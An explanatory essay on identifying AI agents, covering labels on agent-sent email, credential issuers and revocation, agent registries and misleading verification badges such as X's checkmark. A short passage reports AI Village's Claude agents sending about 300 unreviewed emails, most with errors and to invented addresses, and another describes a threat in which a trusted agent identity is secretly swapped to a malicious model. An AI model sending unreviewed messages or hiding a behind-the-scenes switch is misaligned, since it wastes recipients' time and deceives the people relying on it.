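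For the bicycle email, the best choice is a visible line such as "I am an AI agent arranging a collection for the customer named below." It can be read in any mail program, including by a dispatcher who receives the email after it has been forwarded, and it follows the European Commission's example of a label at the top of the message. The courier can't prove that the line is true, but few people have a reason to pretend to be software. The agent should also add the Auto-Submitted header, particularly to its replies, because that is where mail loops begin.

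### Drafted by an agent or sent by one

Jacob Palme's 1990s forerunner of Auto-Submitted was meant to show whether a message was sent "with or without explicit human control". That is still the most useful distinction. Under Moore's rules, a person who sends a message by hand shouldn't mark it as automatic, no matter what helped her write it. Google follows a similar principle. Its *Manage flow attribution visibility (beta)* says that an action may appear under the owner's name if the owner reviewed it.

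The courier has practical reasons to know when an agent sends email unaided. A human may not have read the address or the promised time, and may not read the reply. If the dispatcher replies that the driver needs someone at the door with a key, he needs to know whether a person will see that before the van leaves. Unreviewed agents can also waste a lot of other people's time. Over two weeks in 2025, AI Village's Claude agents wrote about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained errors, and most went to addresses the agents had invented, so they didn't reach the intended recipients. Willison objected more to sending unsolicited email without human review than to the mistakes.

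If the woman reads the draft, corrects the time and presses "Send", the courier can hold her to the email as it would to any other, and has little reason to care who wrote it. A friend who receives a letter of condolence might care very much, but that is a matter of manners between the two of them, and an email header is a poor way to settle it.

Approval counts only if it applies to the actual message. Under the settings described in Google's *Require approval for flows*, users can permanently approve some sensitive steps. Steps that share data outside the company currently need approval each time unless an administrator has waived it, but Google plans to let users choose automatic approval for these too. An email sent under a standing approval should carry the agent's mark, because nobody read it before it went out. An email that the agent changes after the user approves it should also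 carry the mark.

As in a chat, the mark should go on individual messages rather than the whole thread, because the woman may approve the first email and leave the agent to answer the courier's questions about the gate. Gmail already lets recipients see who sent a message when a human assistant writes from an executive's account, as Google's *Work with delegated Gmail accounts from mobile devices* (2026) describes. Mail programs could show "sent by her AI agent" in the same place if providers agreed on a header for it.

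## Choosing who issues an agent's credentials and who can withdraw them

The reliability of a credential depends on its issuer, whether the credential arrives with a web request, a payment or an email. The relying party has to judge whether the issuer could know that its statement was true, and whether it will revoke the credential once the statement stops being true.

### What each issuer knows at first hand

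Six kinds of organisation could plausibly issue credentials for the bicycle buyer's agent, and each sees a different part of the purchase.

| Issuer | What it knows at first hand | What it has to take on trust | When it should revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Which model, code and instructions the agent runs on | Whether the person logged in is the real customer | Someone steals a key, or the agent shuts down |
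| Platform | Which account sent a message, and how its past deals went | Whether the account holder or software is typing | A thief takes over the account |
| Domain registry or certificate authority | Who controls a name such as `agent.example` | What the agent at that name does | The name changes hands |
| Payment network, with the customer's bank | Which account pays, and which earlier payments the customer disputed | What the customer asked the agent to buy | The customer cancels the card |
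| Government | Who a person or company legally is | Which agents that person or company runs | The company dissolves |
| Independent evaluator | How one version of the agent performed in its tests | Whether the operator still runs that version | The version changes |

The claim that matters most to the marketplace is that the agent may spend €300. Only the woman knows this at first hand, so it isn't in the table and she signs the grant herself. Her bank could issue a credential with the same limit, but it would be passing on what she told it.

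An issuer that vouches for something it hasn't checked is repeating someone else's claim under its own name. Suppose a certificate authority confirms that a company controls `agent.example`, and adds to the same credential the company's own claim that its agent is good at shopping. A marketplace that trusts the authority about domain names will probably believe the claim about shopping too. If the agent turns out to be bad at shopping, the authority must either revoke the whole credential, including the correct part, or leave a false statement in circulation. If each claim has its own credential from a separate issuer, the issuer of the false one can revoke it without affecting the others.

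*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Zou and colleagues point out that an ordinary web certificate ties a key to a domain name but leaves out who built the agent, what code it runs and who authorised its use. Their identity card for agents has separate signatures for the developer, the code package, the operator and the setting the agent works in. An attacker who takes over the operator's systems still can't forge the developer's signature. But a signed code package shows only that the developer published that code, so the marketplace also needs assurance that the operator is running it. The paper leaves detailed proofs and performance tests to later work.

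How far an evaluator's claim can be trusted depends especially on who did the checking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, therefore uses one form of report with three levels of evidence. At the lowest level, the institution that deploys the agent asserts that the agent is reliable and supplies its own records. The next level requires tests of the agent in its real environment, and the highest requires a qualified outside assessor to run those tests. An agent that fails a minimum safety requirement gets no profile, even if its average performance is high.

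Relying on more issuers makes it more likely that a check can't be completed. If a marketplace needs live answers from three issuers and each is available 99.9% of the time, all three are available at once about 99.7% of the time. That leaves roughly 26 hours a year when the marketplace can't complete a check, compared with 9 for one issuer. A marketplace should therefore ask only for the claims it needs. For a used bicycle, the operator's signature, the woman's grant and confirmation from the payment network are probably enough. A government credential would make more sense if the agent were opening a bank account.

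### The case for a single registry

The alternative is a single registry that lists every agent and who is responsible for it. A marketplace would know where to complain about a misbehaving agent, and a small courier company could check one source instead of learning which of fifty issuers deserve trust.

A registry that records every registration can also detect duplicates, which is harder for separate issuers. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a federation of competing companies that register agents, with one shared index of the hardware behind them so that nobody can register the same device twice. A company may also run its own section outside the shared index. A dishonest company could then give one device many identities, and outsiders would have to compare records to discover this.

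The main objection is concentration of power. A registry that can remove an agent can end its business everywhere, so anyone with a grievance against an agent will press the registry to remove it. Amazon spent ten months in court trying to keep Perplexity's Comet out of its shop, and has so far failed. If registration were compulsory, a company in Amazon's position could press the registry instead, and removal would shut the agent out of every other shop too. Drake acknowledges the risk even in a federated design, because a captured or unresponsive governing body would degrade the whole shared section.

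Small developers would also pay more for each agent. A €500 registration fee would be trivial for a company with a million customers, but the bicycle buyer would pay all of it for an agent she built herself. As in the related email proposal, Drake would accept agents without security hardware at a lower level of trust. This helps only if marketplaces accept that level, and cautious ones may require the highest.

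The surveillance risk depends on how services check agents. If the marketplace, the pharmacy and the housing website all query the registry on every visit, the registry gets a record of where each agent goes. In Drake's design, services can check signed tokens themselves with saved public keys, and the companies that issue tokens must delete their issuance logs within 24 hours. But the identifiers are permanent, so services could still compare records about a personal agent's owner. Drake partly addresses this by letting an agent prove its level of trust without revealing its identifier.

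A shared directory of issuers would provide much of the benefit of a single registry with less risk. It would list which claims each issuer checks and where the issuer publishes its keys and announces revocations, and marketplaces would choose which issuers to accept. Duplicates would be harder to detect than with a single registry. That seems acceptable for shopping, but it might not be for activities like share trading, where regulators already license the participants and a single registry of agents would add little to their power.

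### Proposals and their backers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has done the most prominent official work, but it hasn't proposed a registry. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Its questions include whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, whether to tie it to particular hardware, and how to issue, update and revoke keys. The planned project covers agents inside organisations, where one employer can control both the agents and the systems they use. A possible later stage would cover "external agents from untrusted sources", which is how a marketplace would class the bicycle buyer's agent.

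The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session on the results. NIST then began a series of posts. The first, *Back to the Future*, argues that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them, instead of borrowing a person's password. It acknowledges that consumer agents are harder cases, because a shop has little control over their identity. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes login standards, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

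In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting login and access tokens. They advise federal agencies and cloud providers on how to issue, check and revoke tokens, according to Jadhav (2026) in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. The second post in the agent series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October. The project is still at an early stage. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI, or "super intelligence", is the page's new term for AI) lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". The centre has released a summary of the responses but not yet a draft project description.

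Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, wants agencies to start with "a common identity system" that covers AI agents. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), he argued at a defence conference in August that government security used to give each user and device as little access as possible, but agents now receive everything they need to work independently. A common system is easier to justify inside a government, which can order its agencies to use it, than on the open web.

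In July, Vint Cerf, who helped design the protocol that connects the internet's separate networks, joined a project to give AI agents identities. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reports that he is on the advisory council of Innovation Labs, a division of the domain-registry company Identity Digital. The division's design, DNSid, would give each agent a lasting identity tied to an existing domain name. This is a sensible use of registries' first-hand knowledge of who controls a name. As with Web Bot Auth, though, relying parties would need another way to find out who is behind a name. Identity Digital also has a commercial interest in making domain names the basis of agent identity.

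The last two designs differ on whether agents need registrars. Drake models the system on domain names, with a governing body that sets the rules, registry operators that keep the databases and competing registrars that enrol agents. Where possible, each identity depends on a security chip or similar device whose key nobody can copy. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, agents create their own identifiers, and a shared database, generally a blockchain, stores them and records revocations. Its ABCD Framework adds a fingerprint of the model, checks on its behaviour and a signed link to a responsible human.

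| Proposal | Who would vouch for the agent | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| NIST project | Mainly the organisation that deploys it | Concept paper published; comments open; no draft project description yet |
| US intelligence identity service | Government | Office planned to start pilots in autumn 2026 |
| DNSid | Whoever controls the domain name | Design submitted to a standards body, which gives it no official standing |
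| Agent Identity Registry System | Accredited registrars | Individual Internet-Draft with no official standing; due to expire on 31 October 2026; beta service with just over 20 test identities |
| ABCD Framework | The agent's own key, a human owner and other issuers | Research proposal |

Anyone can submit an individual Internet-Draft to the IETF. Drake lists three working services, the beta registrar and two sites that accept its tokens. All three come from one company, so they aren't yet evidence that competing registrars could work together.

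### How long a stolen credential keeps working

Revocation works only if relying parties find out about it. Suppose someone steals the bicycle agent's credential and its secret key, and the operator notices after six hours. The table shows how long the thief could use them.

| Arrangement | Longest exposure |
|---|---|
| 30-day credential that nobody rechecks | 30 days |
| 30-day credential; relying parties refresh keys hourly | 6 h + 1 h = 7 hours |
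| The same, but the issuer takes an hour to publish the change | 6 h + 1 h + 1 h = 8 hours |
| 15-minute credential that the thief can't renew | 15 minutes |
| 15-minute credential that the thief can renew until the operator notices | 6 h + 15 min = 6¼ hours |

The 30-day figure applies if the theft happens just after the issuer signs the credential. The extra hour in the third row is realistic because Drake gives registry operators up to an hour to publish a change to a registrar's signing keys.

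In the seven-hour case, most of the exposure comes from the six hours before anyone notices the theft. Refreshing revocation lists every minute instead of every hour would shorten the exposure by 59 minutes, while noticing the theft after one hour instead of six would shorten it by five hours. A marketplace may therefore limit the damage more by promptly notifying the operator and the customer of each purchase than by constantly checking revocation lists.

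A credential that expires quickly limits the damage from theft even if nobody notices it, provided the thief can't renew the credential. NIST warns that many agents carry long-lived access keys, often stored unprotected in settings files and logs. It also notes that many agents exist only briefly, and that not everyone who deploys them realises their credentials should be short-lived too. The bicycle agent works for one evening, so a 30-day credential would give a thief 29 more days to use it, with no benefit to the woman.

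Very short credential lifetimes put more load on the issuer. A million agents renewing every 15 minutes would make about 1,100 requests a second, and a 20-minute outage at the issuer would leave all of them without a valid credential. Credentials that last a few hours are a reasonable compromise for most shopping. If a marketplace can't reach the revocation list, it can still let the agent read listings, but it should hold payments until it can check the list.

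The power to revoke should stay with whoever knows the claim has become false. The woman can withdraw her grant, and the operator can withdraw its agent's key. The marketplace can stop accepting a credential but can't revoke it for anyone else. An operator shouldn't be able to erase an evaluator's record of a failed test. Drake goes further and never revokes an identity, only the things attached to it, such as its link to a device. This stops an operator from erasing an agent's bad record by revoking its identity, but it also stops an innocent owner from clearing a record that a thief created.

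### When the model behind an identifier changes

An operator can replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name or key. The operator's signature is still accurate after the change, but the evaluator's credential isn't, because the evaluator tested a different system.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* ties each test result to one deployment, including the model version, tools, access rights and accountable owner. A new model, new tools or wider access can void the result or require a partial retest, while other changes don't affect it. The woman's grant can remain valid after a model change because it describes what she allows, not how well the agent works. But she may have chosen this agent because of its old model, so the operator should tell her about the change.

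An operator usually knows about a change to its agent before anyone else and may prefer not to disclose it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes an attacker who builds up a good reputation and then secretly switches to a malicious model. The paper proposes including a fingerprint of the model in the agent's identity and comparing the agent's behaviour with what that model should do. It argues that this would reveal a switch even if an attacker had compromised the issuer.

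That seems too optimistic for a marketplace, which can't fingerprint a model running on somebody else's computer. The framework deliberately leaves out special hardware that might help prove what is running there. A behaviour check could catch a clumsy replacement, but a malicious model could shop normally for weeks and then send one payment to a swindler. Evaluators should therefore also put an expiry date on their results and retest without warning.

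### A thousand copies of one agent

Software is easy to copy, so a limit on each agent may fail when an operator runs many copies. A marketplace that allows each agent 10 messages an hour would allow a thousand copies 10,000 messages an hour, so it should count messages by operator instead. The running total of spending it keeps for each grant already limits what the copies can spend together.

If all the copies share a key, nobody can revoke one copy's access without revoking the rest. Each copy should have its own key and a short-lived credential from the operator. If one copy is hijacked, the operator can stop it without interrupting 999 other customers' purchases.

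*Who is the 'I' in AI?* argues that central registration suits agents poorly, because people can copy and retire them at machine speed on platforms with no common registrar. This is a good argument against registering every copy centrally, but a weaker one against registering operators, since a registered operator could issue credentials to its own copies in milliseconds. Registration would also make it harder to start again under a new name after a ban.

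Drake tries to make fake identities expensive by requiring a separate physical device for each one at the higher levels of trust. If a device cost €30, a thousand identities would cost €30,000. A spammer who earned €5 from each identity would lose money, but a swindler who stole €240 with each would still profit. Another limitation is that the device identifies a machine, and an operator could run many copies of an agent on the same machine.

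*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes a separate profile for any platform on which people build agents, covering the limits that the platform enforces on all of them. If one agent breaks through such a limit, the profiles of all the agents that depend on that limit become void. This penalizes agents that did nothing wrong, but they may have the same flaw.

### Operators that close and issuers that fail

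When an operator closes, its domain name, such as `agent.example`, may eventually go back on sale. A swindler who buys it can publish new keys there and inherit the trust that marketplaces gave the old operator. Marketplaces should treat a complete change of keys after a long silence as a new operator. In Drake's design, nobody can reuse an old identifier or a retired name, which avoids the problem for the agents it covers.

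If an issuer signs a 30-day credential on the day it closes, somebody has to keep publishing its revocations for another 30 days. Before closing, the issuer should either arrange for this or revoke all its credentials.

A thief who steals an issuer's signing key can do more damage than one who steals an agent's. In Drake's design, the thief could forge tokens for any identity that the registrar manages, but not for those of other registrars. This limit is important. If each of 50 issuers had a 1% chance of losing its key in a year, the chance that at least one did would be

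1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%,

assuming that the thefts were independent. If every issuer could vouch for every agent, any one of those thefts would endanger all of them.

Relying parties can respond by rejecting the issuer's credentials, but this also shuts out its honest customers until they find another issuer. A marketplace that gets 40% of its agent orders through one issuer will hesitate to do this. It could accept at least two issuers for each kind of claim and encourage operators to hold a spare credential from another issuer.

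If an issuer's signing key is stolen, a service can't keep accepting credentials just because they are dated before the theft, since the thief can write any date. A public log of credentials would show which ones existed before the theft. Major browsers already require something similar for web certificates. A log for agents should contain fingerprints of the credentials rather than customers' names, so that it doesn't reveal who uses an agent.

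A dishonest issuer is harder to detect, because its signatures on false statements are valid. Drake relies on audits, comparisons between issuers' records and reputation services that look for suspicious patterns. Separate issuers also help, because an issuer bribed to invent an operator still can't produce the woman's grant or a payment from her bank.

### Who pays when a credential was wrong

An issuer should be liable for the accuracy of its claim and for revoking the credential on time, but not for everything the agent does. If a certificate authority correctly confirmed which company controls `agent.example`, it shouldn't have to pay when that company's agent buys the wrong bicycle.

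Suppose a thief steals an agent's key at noon. The operator notices at 18:00 and tells the issuer, which has promised to publish revocations within an hour but doesn't publish this one until 21:00. The marketplace refreshes its list at 22:00. A fair contract could make the operator responsible for losses until 19:00, when the promised hour ended, the issuer for losses between 19:00 and 21:00, and the marketplace for losses in the last hour, because it chose how often to refresh. No general rule imposes this split, so the parties would have to agree to it beforehand. A seller has no contract with the issuer and no say in these choices, so the marketplace should cover her loss and recover the money from whoever was at fault.

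Before accepting an issuer, a relying party should put these questions to it:

- What did you check, and how? "The company signed our challenge with the key published at `agent.example`" is a useful answer. "This is a verified agent" isn't.
- What did you copy from the applicant without checking?
- When did you check it, and which changes make you check again?
- How soon do you publish a revocation? Ask for a test credential, have the issuer revoke it, and time how long your own system keeps accepting it.
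- Who pays you? An evaluator whose income comes from the operators it tests has a reason to pass them.
- What are you liable for, and up to what amount? If the limit is the €5 fee for the credential, the relying party is carrying almost all the risk of a €240 purchase.
- Who takes over your revocation list if you close?
- How can an operator or a customer appeal against a refusal or a revocation? The issuer should give its reasons, name a person who can reverse the decision and set a deadline. A two-week appeal is no use to someone whose agent has until Friday to buy a bicycle.

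## How verification badges mislead when agents carry them

Unlike a marketplace, the bicycle seller can't ask an issuer what it checked and when. She sees a small tick beside a name and has to guess what it means. Even when a platform has done an honest check, she may draw a false conclusion from the tick. Agents make this more likely because most badges date from a time when the person or company behind an account also wrote its messages.

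### Four ways a badge misleads

A platform can change what it checks before granting a badge without changing the badge itself. Twitter, now called X, did this in November 2022, when it began selling the blue checkmark it had previously given to people whose identity it had confirmed. Someone soon bought one for a fake account of the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter took about eight hours to remove the account. By then Eli Lilly had lost billions of dollars in market value, though the paper notes that it is hard to establish that the post caused the fall.

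A badge can also describe a person while an agent does the writing. Suppose the marketplace has checked the bicycle buyer's passport and put "verified" beside her name. When her agent messages the seller, the badge is still accurate, because the account belongs to her. But the seller will probably assume that she wrote the question and will read the answer. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) quotes X's risk assessment, in which the checkmark was meant to indicate "that a real human operates an account". That becomes false once the owner hands the account to an agent, even though the owner's phone number and payment card, which X required, stay the same.

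People may take a badge that identifies a company or a public figure as approval of whatever the account posts. *What sets Verified Users apart?* (Paul, Khattar and colleagues, 2019) reports that Twitter repeatedly denied that verification was an endorsement, but users still treated authentic accounts as credible. In 2017, Twitter stopped taking verification requests after critics accused it of lending political extremists respectability by verifying them. Badges on agents' accounts create the same problem. If a bicycle shop's agent promises a lifetime guarantee on a second-hand frame, the badge shows that the account belongs to the shop, but not that anybody there agreed to the guarantee. The customer may still be entitled to rely on the promise, but that depends on the law and the circumstances, not on the badge alone. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger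 whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about refunds.

Finally, the badge can end up with the wrong person. Anyone can type a tick emoji after their name or draw one on their profile picture, and a thief can take over an account with a real badge. In July 2020, attackers who had got into Twitter's internal tools used the verified accounts of Barack Obama, Apple and others to ask the public for bitcoin. Xiao and colleagues point out that verification was never meant to prevent takeovers, just as a website's genuine certificate doesn't stop someone from breaking into the site. A swindler who runs agents can also buy an account instead of breaking into one, and has good reason to pay for an old account with a tick and years of good ratings, since a new account has neither.

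### How Twitter's checkmark became a subscription

Twitter launched verified accounts in June 2009, after the baseball manager Tony La Russa sued it, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's 120 Million X Decision*. Impersonators were annoying celebrities and confusing other users. Well-known people could apply for the blue checkmark, and Twitter would confirm that they were who they claimed to be, owned the account and were notable.

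Twitter's old verification badge confirmed that the real person or organisation knew about an account and approved of it, but not that they wrote its posts. A press officer could therefore write all of a senator's posts without making her badge false, and by that standard an agent could too. Readers who took the badge as evidence of who was writing, rather than who controlled the account, were already inferring more than it confirmed.

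The old system had other weaknesses. In 2021 Twitter tried to open verification to ordinary users, but it halted the expansion after facing high demand and verifying some fake accounts.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On 9 November the company began offering the checkmark to anyone who paid $7.99 a month, and impostors soon used it to pose as Donald Trump, LeBron James and the games company Valve. Twitter suspended the scheme on 11 November and brought it back on 12 December for accounts at least 90 days old with a confirmed phone number. In April 2023 it started removing the checkmark from people verified under the old rules who had not subscribed. While both groups had the checkmark, two accounts that looked equally verified could have gone through completely different checks, and readers could not tell them apart at a glance.

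X later added an optional check of government identity documents. It displayed "This account has been ID verified" for subscribers who passed the check and "This account is verified" for those who skipped it.

### The Commission's case against X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. It was the first fine under that law. The breaches concerned X's checkmark (€45 million), its public archive of advertisements (€35 million) and researchers' access to public data (€40 million).

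The relevant article forbids platforms from designing interfaces that deceive users or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Commission argued that X had kept a badge people had trusted for 13 years but removed most of the checks behind it. X said that staff reviewed every application to some degree. Using X's figures for staff and applications, the Commission calculated that reviews took at most 53 to 79 seconds on average.

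X had also replaced the requirement that an account be "authentic" with a requirement that it be "non-deceptive", so fictional characters could qualify. The Commission's example is a verified account called @EcomDonaldDuck, whose name is obviously fictional. An invented cyclist called Anna, with an AI-generated photograph and an agent to answer her messages, could meet the same requirements and would be much more convincing than Donald Duck.

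People saw the checkmark in the timeline, but the explanation of what it meant was three clicks away. X also ranked subscribers' replies higher without telling readers that payment was the reason. Under the old system, verified accounts had been prominent because their owners were famous, so the paid boost made subscribers' accounts look important too.

X warned in its risk assessment that some users might wrongly believe it had verified subscribers' identities, yet it told the Commission that it had done no research into how users understood the checkmark. Users who made this mistake could lose money. In one case, a traveller complained about a missing refund to what looked like a booking company's verified account, but the account was fake and its owner tried to defraud customers.

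Among its ten objections, X argued that the average user knew what the checkmark meant from news coverage and X's help pages, that the Commission hadn't tested users' understanding, and that the survey it cited was small, American and mostly the work of students. X also argued that all verification systems make mistakes and that the law doesn't require platforms to verify users. Poland's communications regulator, UKE, notes in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025) that the Commission accepts that platforms don't have to verify users. They still may not call users verified when they haven't verified them. The Commission replied that most of the news coverage was in English and couldn't have reached all of X's more than 100 million users in the EU. It added that a deception this obvious didn't need a consumer survey to prove it.

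That last reply is convincing about the word "verified", which was untrue for any account whose owner nobody had identified, but less so about how many Europeans the checkmark misled, which the Commission didn't measure. Germany's regulator had told the Commission early in the investigation that X's explanations were transparent and that press coverage should have made people somewhat aware. From May to September 2025, X showed a banner about the checkmark in every language of the European Economic Area and counted more than 90 million unique impressions. The Commission objected that each user saw the banner only once but kept seeing the checkmark afterwards.

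### The appeal and the new wording

The Commission told X to stop describing users as verified without a reliable check, to explain the checkmark more prominently, to end the misleading boost and to publicise these changes. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026) reported in March that X had submitted its remedies. By July X was describing its checkmarked users as "premium" instead of "verified", according to The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026).

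X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X's case (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The Commission says it is ready to defend the fine in court. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee have called the decision a pretext for eventually banning X, which Tech Policy Press disputes. The Commission published the 181-page decision in May, months after the committee had released a copy (MLex, *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*, 2026).

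"Premium" is accurate, but a reader who sees only the tick in a busy timeline may never see the word. Someone who uses both Instagram and X also has to remember that a tick means an identity check on Instagram and a subscription on X. When the Commission made its comparison, Meta sold its badge on Facebook and Instagram too, but required a government photo ID for it.

The same reasoning could apply to a platform that left "verified human" beside an agent's messages. But if the platform is a marketplace and the reader is a consumer, the case might fall under the EU's older law on unfair commercial practices, and the DSA's article on deceptive design excludes anything that law already covers.

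### What people think a badge means

Xiao and colleagues ran the survey that X criticised. In January 2023 they put 37 questions to 300 American adults, recruited online to match the US population by age, gender and race. They excluded one respondent, who had named Bill Clinton as the current president.

The survey first asked respondents to say in their own words what a verified badge meant in general, and 61% wrote that the account holder was who they claimed to be. When given a list of possible requirements, 87% of the 299 respondents chose confirmation of identity. When asked what Twitter required for a blue checkmark at the time of the survey, 154 people (52%) still chose confirmation of identity, although Twitter did not require it.

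They hadn't simply missed the news about payment. On the same question, 170 respondents correctly said that the checkmark required a paid subscription. Since

154 + 170 − 299 = 25,

at least 25 people must have believed both that Twitter charged for the checkmark and that it confirmed identity. This is a reasonable thing to believe, because people pay for passports too. But it means that telling users about the price doesn't correct their belief about the check, which counts against X's argument from publicity.

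Respondents understood Twitter's other checkmarks less well. Twitter had introduced a gold one for businesses and a grey one for governments, and Xiao and colleagues found that 80% of respondents didn't know what gold meant and 87% didn't know what grey meant. Only 9% and 5%, respectively, answered correctly. Some thought the colours indicated more expensive subscriptions, and others thought they marked accounts that Twitter had verified before the change. A purple tick for agents would probably be misunderstood in much the same way.

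The researchers suggest that older people and those less familiar with technology may misunderstand the checkmark slightly more often, but neither relationship was statistically significant. Even among the 62 people who rated their own digital knowledge highest, 47% thought Twitter confirmed identity.

The survey took place before Twitter had removed the old checkmarks. Respondents who thought a checkmark required proof of identity were wrong about the rules at the time, but many of the checkmarks they saw every day did belong to people whose identity Twitter had confirmed. The 2023 figures can't show whether the misunderstanding has since shrunk or has persisted among people who never heard about the change.

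The evidence conflicts on whether a badge makes people believe what an account posts. Paul and colleagues cite earlier research in which verified status was among the strongest predictors that people would find a Twitter user credible. But Xiao and colleagues summarise two 2019 studies that found no such effect. Vaidya and colleagues found that people didn't treat the badge as a sign of credibility and were no more willing to share a verified account's posts. Edgerly and Vraga found that the badge made no significant difference to how people judged a news-related tweet or its source. In the 2023 survey, only 7% of respondents mentioned credibility or factual reliability when they explained what a badge meant.

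X cited the study by Vaidya and colleagues in its defence, but the Commission considered it irrelevant because the case was about who ran an account, not whether its posts were true. That distinction matters even more in a sale, where the bicycle seller needs to know who will owe her €240 if the payment fails, not whether the buyer's posts are true. Most people think a badge shows who that is. None of these studies tested a badge on an account that an agent was using.

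### Why browsers gave up their badges

Web browsers have had a similar problem with identity indicators. For years they showed a company's name beside the web address, often in green, if the company had bought an "extended validation" certificate. Before issuing one, a certificate authority had to check that the company legally existed. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc. in Kentucky and obtained such a certificate for it. The certificate was accurate, but browsers could then show the same name for his site as for the well-known payments company Stripe, which is registered in another state. Few visitors would have thought to check which company the name referred to.

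The main study of this indicator is *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), by Christopher Thompson and colleagues at Google. In a field experiment, they hid the company name from some Chrome users and compared how the two groups behaved on sites that had these certificates. Most measures of behaviour didn't change. Observing people during their ordinary browsing was a much better test than asking them in a laboratory whether they felt safe. The experiment can't show whether users failed to notice the name or noticed it and didn't care, but either way the name wasn't protecting many of them. Chrome moved the name into a menu that September, and Firefox did the same a month later.

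The browser padlock meant that the connection was encrypted, so nobody could read or change the data in transit. Many people thought it meant that the site was safe, but nearly all phishing sites use encryption too. When Google tested people's understanding in 2021, only 11% knew precisely what the padlock meant. In 2023 Chrome replaced it with an icon of two sliders, which suggests settings rather than safety.

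Xiao and colleagues compare checkmarks with browser security indicators, since both are supposed to show who controls something. The comparison is useful but incomplete. Browsers could drop the padlock because encryption had become normal, and they could warn people about the few sites without it. Agents that identify themselves are still too rare for a marketplace to warn people only about those that don't. But a marketplace can follow browsers in removing a reassuring symbol that most people misread, and replace it with a few plain words.

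### Rules for a badge on an account that an agent may use

A badge should name the claim, the issuer and the date. "ID checked by bikes.example, March 2026" is longer than a tick, but it stays true whoever is typing. "Verified human" can become false as soon as an agent takes over the account, and if the agent works through the account holder's ordinary browser, the marketplace may never find out. So where a platform can't detect agents reliably, its badge should describe a check it has already made rather than who is using the account now.

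The date shows the seller how old the check is. It also protects her when the rules change. If each badge has its own wording and date, a platform that starts checking less can't pass off the new check as the old one. If Twitter's badges had read "Identity confirmed by Twitter, 2014", Twitter would have had to use different wording on its subscribers' badges.

A single badge should never stand for "human", "paid" and "authorised" together. A fee shows that somebody has a payment card. It can also discourage some spam, as a former Twitter employee told the Commission, but the same person called $8 a trivial amount for governments that run manipulation campaigns. On a marketplace, "authorised" is the most dangerous of the three words because it doesn't tell the seller what the agent is authorised to do. The marketplace should instead show "Buyer has approved this €240 payment", and only once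 the buyer has approved that payment.

The platform should suspend any badge about a person that appears beside messages while an agent is writing them. X's rules offer a precedent. Subscribers who change their name, photo or handle lose their checkmark until X has reviewed the account. Otherwise, a swindler could buy a checkmark under one name and then pose as a bank. The rule is hard on honest people who only want a new photo, and it wouldn't catch someone who buys an account and changes nothing on it. Suspending a badge during an agent's session is much less of a burden, because the platform needs no review and can restore the badge as soon as the person starts typing again.

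Removing all the information would be a mistake, though, because the seller benefits from knowing that the agent acts for a person whose identity was checked, and that person has earned the benefit of her check. The label on the agent's messages could read "AI agent replying for a member whose ID we checked in March 2026". The table applies these rules to the marketplace's badges.

| Badge | When an agent starts writing | When the account's name changes | When the account changes hands |
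|---|---|---|---|
| "ID checked by bikes.example, March 2026" | Move it into the agent's label | Suspend until the marketplace rechecks | Withdraw |
| "A person is writing" | Remove at once | Keep | Remove until the marketplace checks again |
| "Paying member" | Keep | Keep | Keep until the subscription ends |
| "Shop's company registration checked, May 2026" | Keep, with "AI agent" beside each message | Suspend until the marketplace rechecks | Withdraw |
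| "Buyer has approved this €240 payment" | Keep; it belongs to the payment | Keep | Suspend and ask the buyer again |

The last column depends on the marketplace noticing changes to the account. A new phone number, device and bank account within a few days are a good reason to check again, though an honest customer who has lost her phone will show the same changes.

Few existing signs follow these rules for agents. Google's badge for automated flows in its office software comes closest. Recipients see it with the names of the flow and its owner, so they can tell who is responsible but not what Google checked. A marketplace would also have to display the badge where users can't write, such as in a strip above the conversation. If the badge appears next to the display name, a user can closely imitate it by adding a tick emoji to their name.

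Badges shouldn't affect ranking either, unless the platform tells people that they do. If a paid badge moves an offer to the top of the seller's inbox, she will probably take its position as a recommendation, and operators with many agents will buy badges to get that position.

### A comprehension test

A platform can find out in a few days whether people understand a badge. It should show them several versions of a realistic conversation on a phone, with the badge at its real size. In one version the buyer writes for herself, in another her agent writes, and in a third a shop's agent answers a customer.

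The first question should be open: "What does this mark tell you?" In the 2023 survey, far more people chose identity from a list than mentioned it in their own words, so a list may prompt people to claim beliefs they wouldn't have come up with. A list is still useful for the second question because it can include the specific mistakes the platform is worried about, such as "a person wrote this message", "the platform recommends this seller" or "the buyer has agreed to pay". The third question should ask what they would do next, because misreading the badge is much less dangerous for someone who would still wait for the payment before handing over the bicycle.

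The results will have some sampling error. If a share *p* of *n* people give an answer, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

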